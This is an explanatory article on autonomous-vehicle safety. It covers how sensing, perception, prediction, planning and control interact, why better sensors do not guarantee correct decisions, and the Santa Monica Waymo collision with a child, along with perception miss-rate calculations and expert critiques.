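# Does Better Perception Guarantee Correct Decisions? Sensors, Autonomy and Safety-Critical Robots

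## How a robot turns sensor data into action

An autonomous robot measures its surroundings with sensors, computes what to do next and does it without waiting for a person's approval. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and delivery drones and some household machines work the same way. A robot is more autonomous the more it chooses and carries out actions without approval. Autonomy matters most for safety-critical decisions, meaning those that can injure or kill someone if they are wrong.

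Developers have been improving sensors and giving robots more autonomy at the same time, but better sensors don't justify more autonomy on their own. Even when a car detects everything around it, whether it does the right thing depends on the steps between a sensor reading and a turn of the wheel.

### From a reading to a braking car

A cyclist might roll out of a side street 40 m ahead of a driverless car doing 40 mph (17.9 m/s) on a city road. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, splits the car's response into five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

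In the sensing stage, cameras, lasers and radar record only pixels, distances and echoes. A cyclist can already be missing from this data if a parked van blocks the line of sight or mud covers a lens.

Perception software uses sensor data to estimate what is around the car, where it is and how it is moving. For example, it might report a cyclist 40 m ahead, crossing at 4 m/s. It can miss an object or report one that isn't there (a false alarm). It can also detect the cyclist but mistake her for a pedestrian or estimate her speed as 2 m/s. The car has to estimate its own position too, usually against a map, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) point out in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. If that estimate is off by half a lane, the car will put the cyclist in the wrong place, however good its cameras are.

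The prediction stage forecasts where everyone nearby will be over the next several seconds. It can fail even with perfect data, because a cyclist's position and speed don't determine whether she is about to brake.

The planner then uses the estimate and the forecast to decide whether to brake hard, brake gently, steer around her or carry on. Even with a correct forecast, it may brake too gently or delay braking until the estimate is more certain. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. On a wet road, the car may then not do what the planner chose.

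Mistakes travel down this chain. Kapse's example is a traffic light: perception gets the light wrong, and the planner, with no fault of its own, produces a path that may end in a collision. Mistakes can also travel in a circle, since the car's own movement changes what its sensors record a moment later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, put this into equations. They write the output of perception as the true scene W plus an error:

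$$\mathrm{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$$

They model three kinds of error: sudden switches, as when a sensor fails or a lorry blocks the view; random noise; and bounded bias, such as a distance reading that is always a little long. Their controller multiplies the perceived deviation from the desired position by a gain K, so it also multiplies any perception error. A car that responds quickly to a real change in the gap ahead will respond just as quickly to a false one. For a simplified vehicle, they derive a condition that keeps the deviation bounded on average, which depends on both the controller's gains and the probability of switching between error states. The harm a perception error does therefore depends partly on the controller that acts on it.

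### What the sensors measure

A camera records light in enough detail for software to read signs and tell a red signal from a green one. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of ways to combine vehicle sensors, lists night driving and direct sun as weak points for cameras. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) adds raindrops, grime and ice to that list in a description of its latest hardware.

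Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return. Light covers the 40 m to the cyclist and back in about 0.27 microseconds, and repeating the measurement in many directions yields a three-dimensional cloud of points. Fog weakens the returning pulses and can add false points to the cloud. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing perception in fog, models the power that returns from range R as proportional to exp(−2αR), where α measures how strongly the fog dims light and the 2 accounts for the round trip. The dataset's dense fog has a visibility of about 50 m, the range at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value. Assuming the fog dims the laser as much as it dims ordinary light, a pulse returning from 50 m has 0.25% of its clear-air strength, because only 5% of the light survives each way. Where light scattered back by the fog is stronger than the return from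 the object, the simulator replaces the object's point with a nearer one, so the cyclist disappears from the cloud and false points appear in front of her.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's range, angle and speed. Rain, fog and darkness affect it much less than they affect cameras. However, its resolution is low, and the strength of the echo depends on the object's material. Metal gives a strong signal, while wood is virtually transparent to radar, according to *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software.

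Because each type of sensor has different weaknesses, developers combine the readings into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion. Better sensing does not necessarily require more sensors. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation car, with a view of up to 500 m. The news site Electrek calculated that this was 42% fewer sensors than in the previous generation, though Waymo claims greater resolution and range. Much less is known about what a planner does when the readings are poor or contradict one another. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving in bad weather, describes the effect of such weather on later decision-making as "largely underexplored", because most work has treated weather as a problem only for sensing.

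### Separate modules or a single network

Engineers call a system with distinct stages modular. Such a system is convenient because they can inspect what each stage passes to the next. If a car brakes unnecessarily, they can check the logs to see whether perception reported an object that wasn't there or the planner overreacted to a real one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave this as the reason his company once used a modular system ("so much easier to debug").

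The handovers between modules also lose information. Kapse notes that a detection module typically passes on a box and a label but drops the surrounding context, so the planner receives "cyclist" without the information that she was looking over her shoulder. Developers also tune perception modules to score well on detection, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that detection scores may be only weakly related to planning. A detector's score could therefore improve without making the car drive any better.

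The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one neural network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Kapse describes an early example, the 1989 vehicle ALVINN. Its network fed a 30-by-32-unit camera image and an 8-by-32-unit laser range image into 29 hidden units, and 46 output units indicated how sharply to turn. End-to-end systems have since grown in scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, as the turning point because it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Developers commonly train such a network in two phases. It first learns to copy competent human drivers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, then trains it on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

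A learned controller is a neural network that wholly or partly chooses a robot's actions. Nebot and Berrio Perez favour learned controllers and argue that the second phase of training could make them safer than humans, though they concede that the results depend on how well designers choose the rewards and how realistic the simulation is. The standard objections are that the reasons for the network's decisions are hard to trace and that it may meet conditions unlike its training data (distribution shift).

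Few current designs are at either extreme, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* criticizes "end-to-end" as an overloaded term. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road elements as intermediate outputs. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer also checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, which is a form of runtime guard. The same document warns against "black box" networks and against relying on cameras alone. The camera warning comes from a competitor of Tesla, which uses only cameras.

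The choice of design affects what can be measured. In a modular car, we can ask whether perception had detected a cyclist whom the planner then failed to account for. A pure end-to-end car may have no separate perception estimate to examine, only the sensor data and the resulting braking.

### Levels of autonomy

Neither design determines how much a person still has to do. The usual scale for this runs from 0 to 5, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, briefly defines the levels.

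| Level | Who drives | Who copes when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person; the system gives momentary warnings or emergency help | The person |
| 1 | The person, with continuous help on either steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | The person, with continuous help on both | The person |
| 3 | The system, while a person stays available | The person, on request |
| 4 | The system, within limited service areas | The system |
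| 5 | The system, on all roads and in all conditions | The system |

The last column comes from ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard that defines the scale. When a Level 3 system loses a radar, it prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several more seconds. A Level 4 system has to bring itself to a stable stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition. In one of the standard's examples, a robotaxi with a fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance.

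The levels of driving automation describe how a system is designed to divide roles between person and car, not how well either performs. A person who ignores the road while using a Level 1 system is still the driver, and a Level 4 car can drive badly. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how Tesla's supervised system can do all the driving to a chosen destination while the person keeps the driver's role, watching, ready to intervene and still responsible. NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention. Waymo's robotaxis run at Level 4, but passengers hail them rather than buy them.

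The "limited service areas" in the table are part of a robot's operating domain, which is the range of places, speeds, weather and traffic it is designed and approved for. A car built for dry city streets has not necessarily failed if it does not set off in a blizzard. Leaving the domain mid-journey is one of the events that require a Level 4 system to bring itself to a safe stop.

### What makes a decision correct

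A robot's decision is correct if it was right given what the robot could have known at the time, so the outcome alone does not prove whether the robot decided correctly. A car that runs a red light has made the wrong decision even if it meets no traffic. If a car brakes for a cyclist, then skids on a patch of oil that its sensors could not have detected and crashes, its decision to brake was still correct.

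What a car "could have known" includes more than what its perception software reported. If the cyclist was clearly visible in the camera image and the software missed her, the information was available, and driving on was a wrong decision whichever stage caused it. If a van hid her completely, the car could not have known she was there, but it could have known about the van and that people step out from behind vans. What a car could have known also depends on its sensors. Radar can detect some things in fog that a car without it would have no way of knowing, so a choice that is excusable without radar may be a mistake with it.

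### How far the car travels before it stops

Stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes bite plus the distance covered while they work. For speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a,

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 17.9 m/s, with firm braking of 7 m/s², the braking distance is about 23 m. A reaction time of 1.5 s adds about 27 m, bringing the total to 50 m, while a reaction time of 0.5 s adds only 9 m, bringing it to 32 m. Both times are illustrations, though NHTSA expects that automated systems may in some circumstances detect a threat and act faster than drivers. If the cyclist is 40 m ahead and stays in the way, the car with the 0.5 s reaction time stops 8 m short of her, and the car with the 1.5 s reaction time hits her at about 26 mph.

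If the slower car had a sensor that detected the cyclist at 60 m instead of 40 m, the planner would have an extra 1.1 s to respond. The car would stop with 10 m to spare if the planner responded immediately, but if it spent the 1.1 s waiting for a more certain estimate, the car would again be 40 m away and the collision would happen as before. Waymo says its radar gives the system "more time to discern an object". Longer range does provide that time, but it helps only if the planner uses it to respond sooner.

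Sometimes even an instant reaction is too late. If the cyclist comes out from behind the van 20 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time because braking alone takes 23 m. At 30 mph, it would stop in just under 20 m, even with the half-second reaction. The outcome depends on how fast the car decides to approach the van, before any sensor can detect the cyclist.

### Fewer errors and no errors

It is easy to confuse the claim that better perception reduces errors with the claim that it guarantees correct decisions. The first means that, over many journeys in the same operating domain, a robot takes fewer wrong actions with a better estimate than it would with a worse one. The second means that the robot takes the right action in every case where its estimate is good enough.

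The claim that better perception reduces failures needs different evidence from the claim that it guarantees correct decisions. Crash records and controlled comparisons can support the first claim, which remains true despite individual failures as long as the failure rate falls. A single case in which the car had an accurate estimate and still chose wrongly refutes the second. No number of miles without a wrong decision can establish the guarantee, because the next mile may contain an exception. Establishing it would take a proof covering perception, prediction, planning and control, and the proof would apply only where its assumptions held.

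## The case that better sensing and more autonomy make robots safer

The argument for giving robots more sensors and more autonomy is that a machine that senses more than a person, and monitors its surroundings constantly, will make fewer harmful mistakes than the person would, even if some of its decisions are wrong.

Waymo makes this case for cars. *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025), from Waymo, describes its driving software as "always alert" and says it respects speed limits. A human driver checks the mirrors one at a time and may be tired, drunk or looking at a phone, while a robotaxi's sensors cover every direction for the whole journey. Waymo now calls its cars "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) treats the company's statistics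 as a sign that its heavy spending on sensors has paid off. Crash statistics alone can't establish that, because they also depend on how the planner drives and where the company chooses to operate.

### Arkin's argument for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made a similar case for weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that autonomous armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About a tenth of them reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

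Arkin argues that robots could carry sensors better suited to a battlefield than human eyes and ears, and could combine information from more sources before firing. He also argues that people misuse the information they have. Fear and anger cloud soldiers' judgement, and people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin discusses this as "scenario fulfillment" and gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Better radar would probably not have prevented that mistake, but a machine that read the altitude correctly and acted on it might have.

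Arkin's other main argument is that a robot does not need to defend itself. A soldier who waits to find out whether an approaching man is armed may be killed. If a robot waits, only hardware is at risk, so it can hold its fire until the evidence is much stronger. But the operator of a remote-controlled robot could wait just as long, so this is a better argument for taking soldiers out of danger than for autonomy.

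To keep such robots within the law, Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a software runtime guard that blocks any lethal action that would break the laws of war or the rules of the mission. He has in mind narrow missions, such as clearing a building, rather than war in general. The governor relies on the robot's own estimate of the scene, so it can't protect a civilian whom the perception software has labelled a combatant. Arkin's claim is about what future robots could do, and he supports it with a design and simulations rather than field results.

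### Why free information should never hurt

Waymo and Arkin both rely on the intuition that more information leads to better choices. The statisticians David Blackwell and I. J. Good formalized it, Blackwell in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) and Good in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If a decision-maker has a correct model of its sensor, information that takes no time or resources to gather never raises the expected loss from a decision.

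Suppose that a robot has to choose an action a without knowing the true state of the world s, such as whether someone is standing in the road. It gives each state a probability p(s), and C(a, s) is the cost of taking action a in state s. Without a sensor, the best it can do is to take the action with the lowest average cost:

$$V_0 = \min_a \sum_s p(s)\,C(a,s)$$

A sensor now produces a reading y, with probability p(y | s) when the true state is s. The robot can choose a different action for each reading, so its expected cost becomes

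$$V_1 = \sum_y \min_a \sum_s p(s)\,p(y \mid s)\,C(a,s)$$

V₁ can't be higher than V₀, because the robot can always ignore the sensor. Let a₀ be the best action without the sensor. After any given reading, the best action has an expected cost no higher than that of a₀. Averaging over all the readings shows that V₁ is no higher than the expected cost of always taking a₀. That cost is V₀, because the probabilities of the different readings sum to 1 in each state. V₁ is lower than V₀ if, after at least one possible reading, another action has a lower expected cost than a₀.

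Blackwell's result goes further by comparing two sensors. Sensor A is at least as useful as sensor B for every possible decision exactly when someone could reproduce B's readings by adding noise to A's. A camera and a lidar together are therefore at least as useful as the same camera alone, since discarding the lidar data leaves the camera's. But a camera and a radar can't be ranked this way, because adding noise can't turn a radar echo into the colour of a traffic light. The theorem supports adding a sensor to a car, but it doesn't settle whether a car with very good cameras can do without lidar.

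The proof also assumes that information is free. On the road, information that takes extra time to process isn't free, because the car keeps moving in the meantime. Another assumption is that the robot picks the action with the lowest expected loss after every reading. Training doesn't ensure this, and some learned policies do worse with more inputs. The hardest condition to meet is that the robot's model of its sensor is correct.

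### When a sensor is worse than none

A small example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a driverless car approaches a spot where the probability of a person being in the road is 0.01. Braking for nobody causes 1 unit of harm, and a collision causes 1,000. Braking for a person causes no harm and always prevents the collision. Without a sensor, the car could drive on every time, causing average harm of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, or brake every time, causing average harm of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so it should always brake.

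Now give the car a sensor that misses 0.1% of people and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty roads. If the car brakes only when the sensor detects someone, its average cost is

$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595$$

or about 0.06, which is 94% lower than without the sensor. Then fog comes down and raises the miss rate to 10%, but the car's software still assumes 0.1%. It goes on driving whenever the sensor detects nobody, and the average cost rises to

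$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 1.0495$$

This is slightly worse than having no sensor at all.

| Conditions | What the car does | Cost of collisions | Cost of needless braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | Always drives on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No sensor | Always brakes | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sensor, clear air | Brakes on a detection | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sensor, fog | Brakes on a detection | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
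| Sensor, fog, correct miss rate | Always brakes | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The fog doesn't contradict the theorem, because the car's model of its sensor is now wrong. The last row of the table shows the result when the software uses the correct miss rate. With these losses, braking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a person is above 1 in 1,001. In clear air, if the sensor detects nobody, that probability falls to about 1 in 94,000, and the car can drive on. In fog it falls only to about 1 in 940, so the car should brake anyway. It would brake on every approach, as if it had no sensor. For a real car, this amounts to recognizing that the fog is outside its operating domain.

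To avoid doing worse in fog than a car without a sensor, a self-driving car must know how reliable its sensor is at that moment, not just on average. If there is fog 5% of the time, the average miss rate is about 0.6%, and a car that uses this figure has an average loss of 0.11 across all weather. That is far below the 0.99 for a car without a sensor, which is consistent with the theorem. But its loss in fog is still 1.05, and the low average doesn't protect the people who cross the road then. A second sensor, such as one that measures visibility, could help, so the theorem gives a reason to monitor the sensors as well as the road.

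Trusting a sensor too much is also more dangerous than trusting it too little. A car that wrongly treats a good sensor as useless brakes every time, for a loss of 0.99, compared with an average loss of about 10 for a car that relies on a sensor that has stopped detecting anyone.

Even when the theorem applies, a lower expected cost doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. In clear air, the car with the sensor hits someone once in every 100,000 approaches, while the car that always brakes never hits anyone. The sensor lowers expected cost only by reducing needless braking. A car that brakes at every possible hazard is useless as transport, so most people would accept some risk of collision in exchange for fewer needless stops, but the right balance depends on the cost that designers assign to a collision. If they rate a collision as worse than about 94,000 needless stops, the car should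 brake every time, even with this sensor in clear air.

### Reaction speed and the Santa Monica collision

The theorem assumes that the robot has time to act on what it learns. Developers claim an advantage here too, because a computer can start braking sooner than a person can. A collision in Santa Monica, California, has become the main public test of that claim.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five cars were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front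 of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation hits her at about 14 mph. Waymo says the difference demonstrates its system's "material safety benefit".

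The speeds allow a rough check. With firm braking of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. The modelled human therefore starts braking about 2.3 m later than the car did, or 0.3 s later at 17 mph. A computer could plausibly react 0.3 s sooner than an attentive person. The benefit is large for such a short time, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

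The 14 mph figure came from an older Waymo model of human driving, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Waymo's established model, NIEON, estimates when an unimpaired driver whose eyes are already on the danger would react. This is a demanding standard, since many real drivers are impaired or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers, compared NIEON with the company's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. The software avoided 75% of the simulated crashes and NIEON avoided 62.5%, according to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022). The result supports the claim about reactions, but Waymo tested its own system in simulation against its own model of a human driver.

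Scanlon and colleagues also distinguish avoiding a dangerous situation from responding well once in one, and their study measures only the response. The Santa Monica comparison has the same limit, because it puts the imaginary human driver in the robotaxi's situation, already travelling at 17 mph beside the queue when the girl appears.

### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman bases his objection on this limit. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes that "there is more to avoiding crashes than reacting quickly". A careful and competent driver passing a school at drop-off time expects a child to run out from between the cars and slows down before any child is visible. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he made the related point that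 old drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite slower reflexes.

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, defends the car. He points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. This is a fair reply if the car is compared with typical drivers, but Koopman compares it with careful ones.

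The NTSB's facts partly support each side. The car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, which doesn't fit Koopman's description of a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". However, the collision happened only about 40 ft (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. The NTSB has not said so, and the inference is weak because a car could leave the zone at 15 mph and reach 17 mph within a few metres by accelerating gently.

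If the robotaxi had passed the queue 2 mph slower, at 15 mph, and braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before it reached her. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from about 15.9 mph (√(17² − 6²)) to a stop.

Suppose the car took 0.5 s to start braking and an attentive human would have taken 0.8 s, which matches the 0.3 s gap worked out above. A human who approached at about 13 mph would also have stopped in time. On these rough numbers, slowing by 4 mph in advance more than makes up for the robot's faster reaction. The girl was also crossing from the car's left to its right and had passed most of its front when the right headlight struck her, so a car that arrived a moment later might have missed her.

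Waymo's 14 mph figure can't resolve the issue Koopman raised, because that issue depends on the approach speed, which the comparison holds fixed. This doesn't prove that a careful driver would have chosen 13 mph.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to determine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The regulator noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It has also asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify school zones, children and groups of children. The car could not have detected the girl behind the SUV, but it could have had data showing that it was outside a school at half past eight in the morning, where it had just dropped someone off. If it had that data and its planner made too little use of it,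 better sensors would not have helped much. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would at least show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Waymo has since built a model that could, in principle, address Koopman's objection. In June, Waymo (2026) announced the Reference Driver, which simulates how a competent person anticipates risks as well as how they react to them. The research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), describes a simulated driver that constantly predicts what other vehicles will do. Surprise builds up as events depart from the prediction, and when it crosses a threshold, the driver makes a new plan to brake, swerve or do both. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two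 situations, a car ahead that brakes suddenly and an oncoming car that cuts across the lane. They then tested it with the same settings in a third, where a car fails to give way at a junction. None of the three involves a pedestrian, let alone a child hidden behind a queue of cars, and Waymo's announcement gives no new estimate for Santa Monica.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not determine the cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but no outcome. It mainly covers a separate NHTSA inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and whether a software update has stopped them from illegally passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. According to NHTSA, the original defect could make a car slow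 down or stop and then pass a school bus whose red lights were flashing, which suggests that at least some of the cars had detected the bus before passing it.

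## The case that better sensing is not enough

Better cameras would not have helped the Waymo cars that seem to have detected a school bus before illegally passing it. Two groups of researchers think this problem goes well beyond school buses. Safety engineers want developers to show that a robot's risk is below an acceptable limit before it goes into service, and their calculations suggest that perception software misses too much to meet that limit. Missy Cummings, Philip Koopman and Noel Sharkey argue that the most dangerous situations depend on context, intentions and consequences, which no sensor measures.

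### How rarely a car may miss someone

Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, asked how often a car's perception software could fail to recognize a person without making the car deadlier than a human driver. Jay Lala leads a research project on dependable vehicles, and his method is a single division. If people tolerate λ deaths per hour of driving, and the car makes n safety-critical decisions per hour, the highest acceptable miss rate per decision is

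$$m = \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Lala puts US road deaths in 2020 at 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, or one death in about 1.8 million hours. He assumes a car makes 10 critical decisions an hour on a highway in daylight, and 100 in city traffic, at night or in bad weather. To match that death rate, the car could miss only one in 18 million decisions on the daylight highway and one in 180 million in the harder conditions. Lala considers a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% excellent for machine learning, but that is 1,800 to 180,000 times too high.

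The death rate Lala uses is reasonable. About 1.34 people died per 100 million miles on US roads in 2020, which matches his figure at an average speed of 41 mph. His numbers of decisions are guesses. He also assumes that every critical decision involves a person the system could fail to detect, and that failing to detect them is always fatal, which makes his limit too strict. But he suspects that critical decisions come every few seconds in difficult conditions, which would make the limit too lenient.

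Whether the car is as safe as a human driver depends on how often it meets a situation in which a miss would kill someone. With a miss rate of 0.01%, it matches human drivers only if that happens no more than once in 180 hours of driving, or about once every six months for someone who drives an hour a day. In a city, a car approaches crossing pedestrians and stationary traffic many times a day. The real gap is probably smaller than Lala's, but it closes only if the car usually recovers from a miss before hitting anyone.

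*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from Intel and the self-driving technology company Mobileye, gives a more careful estimate. It counts only severe misses, meaning those that would change the planner's decision and could cause a serious injury. Using drone recordings of motorway traffic, it estimates that a car spends about 20% of its time in positions where such a miss would cause a collision. To go 100,000 hours between serious crashes, the car can therefore have only one severe miss every 20,000 hours. Human drivers on German motorways have a serious crash about once every 130,000 hours.

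They then ran a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame separately, which gives about 12 misses an hour, or 240,000 times the limit. Counting the three events gives about two an hour, still some 40,000 times the limit. These figures overstate the problem for a real robotaxi, because the detector was an academic one that used lidar alone and the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. They expected commercial systems to do much better but had no data from one.

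Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, also conclude that perception error rates are orders of magnitude higher than any acceptable accident rate, though they don't calculate an hourly figure. They note that detection rates often fall below two-thirds in poor visibility. They still think a car's decisions can be much more reliable than its perception.

### Why a missed frame is not a missed cyclist

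Jack Weast of Intel asks, in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames has failed. He counts an error as a failure only if it stops the car from responding properly to a danger. Perception software processes many frames a second. If it misses a cyclist in one frame but detects her in the frames before and after, tracking software can fill the gap, and a cautious planner leaves enough room to brake a little late.

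In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, gave an example of an error that tracking can catch. A network might be 83% confident that part of an image shows a pedestrian, then only 26% confident in an almost identical frame, where it labels her as probably a road sign. Pedestrians don't turn into road signs within milliseconds, so a simple plausibility check can reject the second label.

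Fränzle and Hein show how a similar principle works across space. They divide the road ahead into 15 cells and suppose that a detector correctly reports 85% of occupied cells but also reports 20% of empty cells as occupied. They also assume that every obstacle that matters covers exactly six cells. The car can therefore treat the road as blocked only if the detector reports at least a certain number of cells as occupied.

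| Reported cells needed | False alarms on an empty road | Misses when there is one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

If the car stops whenever its detector marks even one cell as occupied, it almost never misses an obstacle, even though the detector misses 15% of occupied cells. It also stops on nearly every empty road. A finer grid would improve this trade-off, but the calculation assumes that errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that neighbouring cells will often be wrong together. If the detector cannot pick out a dark tyre on wet tarmac, it misses all six of the tyre's cells at once, and lowering the threshold does little to help.

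Errors can also cluster in time, and then tracking fails. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more make a crash unavoidable. Suppose the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 14 frames in a given run is 1 in 100 trillion. If each miss makes the next frame 90% likely to be missed as well, the chance is about 2.5%, even though the detector still misses 10% of frames overall.

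The misses that Oboril and colleagues found were clustered. The recording had five frames a second, so the three misses lasted over a second each on average, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel 20 m. Much shorter gaps can be dangerous when a car is following another vehicle. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that in highway simulations, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 s led to a collision in 27.3% of runs.

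Tracking also can't help with someone the software has never detected, such as a child who has just stepped out from behind an SUV. *TRIM* (2026), a study of ways to monitor lidar detectors, calls such a miss "silent" because the planner receives no sign that anything is wrong. The planner can therefore protect such a person only by slowing down in advance, as Koopman says a careful driver does outside a school.

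Most perception errors are not critical. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors by how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of them, or how much speed it would lose to a false alarm. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. If only 7% of errors matter, dangerous errors are about 14 times rarer than errors overall, but Lala's smallest gap was a factor of 1,800. Weast proposes closing the rest of the gap by combining two sensor channels, which works only if they fail independently.

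Even a car that met Lala's limit would be hard to certify. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 18 million, a developer would need about 55 million critical decisions without a miss. At 10 decisions an hour, this takes 5.5 million hours, or more than 220 million miles at 41 mph. Waymo's fleet had driven a little over 200 million miles when the company published its lessons in 2026, and every software change weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Nearly all random testing is also uneventful driving, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out. Many safety engineers therefore look to formal proofs and runtime guards instead.

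### Cummings on reasoning under uncertainty

Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks self-driving cars lack one of the two kinds of reasoning that driving requires. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill the gaps. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver uses top-down reasoning to infer the hidden part. Cummings argues that machine learning finds patterns from the bottom up but does not identify what causes them.

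She ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping between clear lane lines is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign means following a rule. Recognizing a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge, because the driver has to work out what the hidden part looks like. Deciding what to do when several signs contradict one another takes expertise. Machine learning handles skill-based tasks well when the sensors work, which may explain why demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads are so impressive. In one of her harder examples, a lorry slowly reversed towards a driverless shuttle. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have, but it couldn't, and the two collided.

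Engineers often respond that they need more training examples, such as thousands of pictures of signs hidden by leaves. Cummings doubts that collecting them would ever end. She also points out that each new sensor needs new training data for every set of conditions it hasn't yet encountered, so improving the sensors can add to this work.

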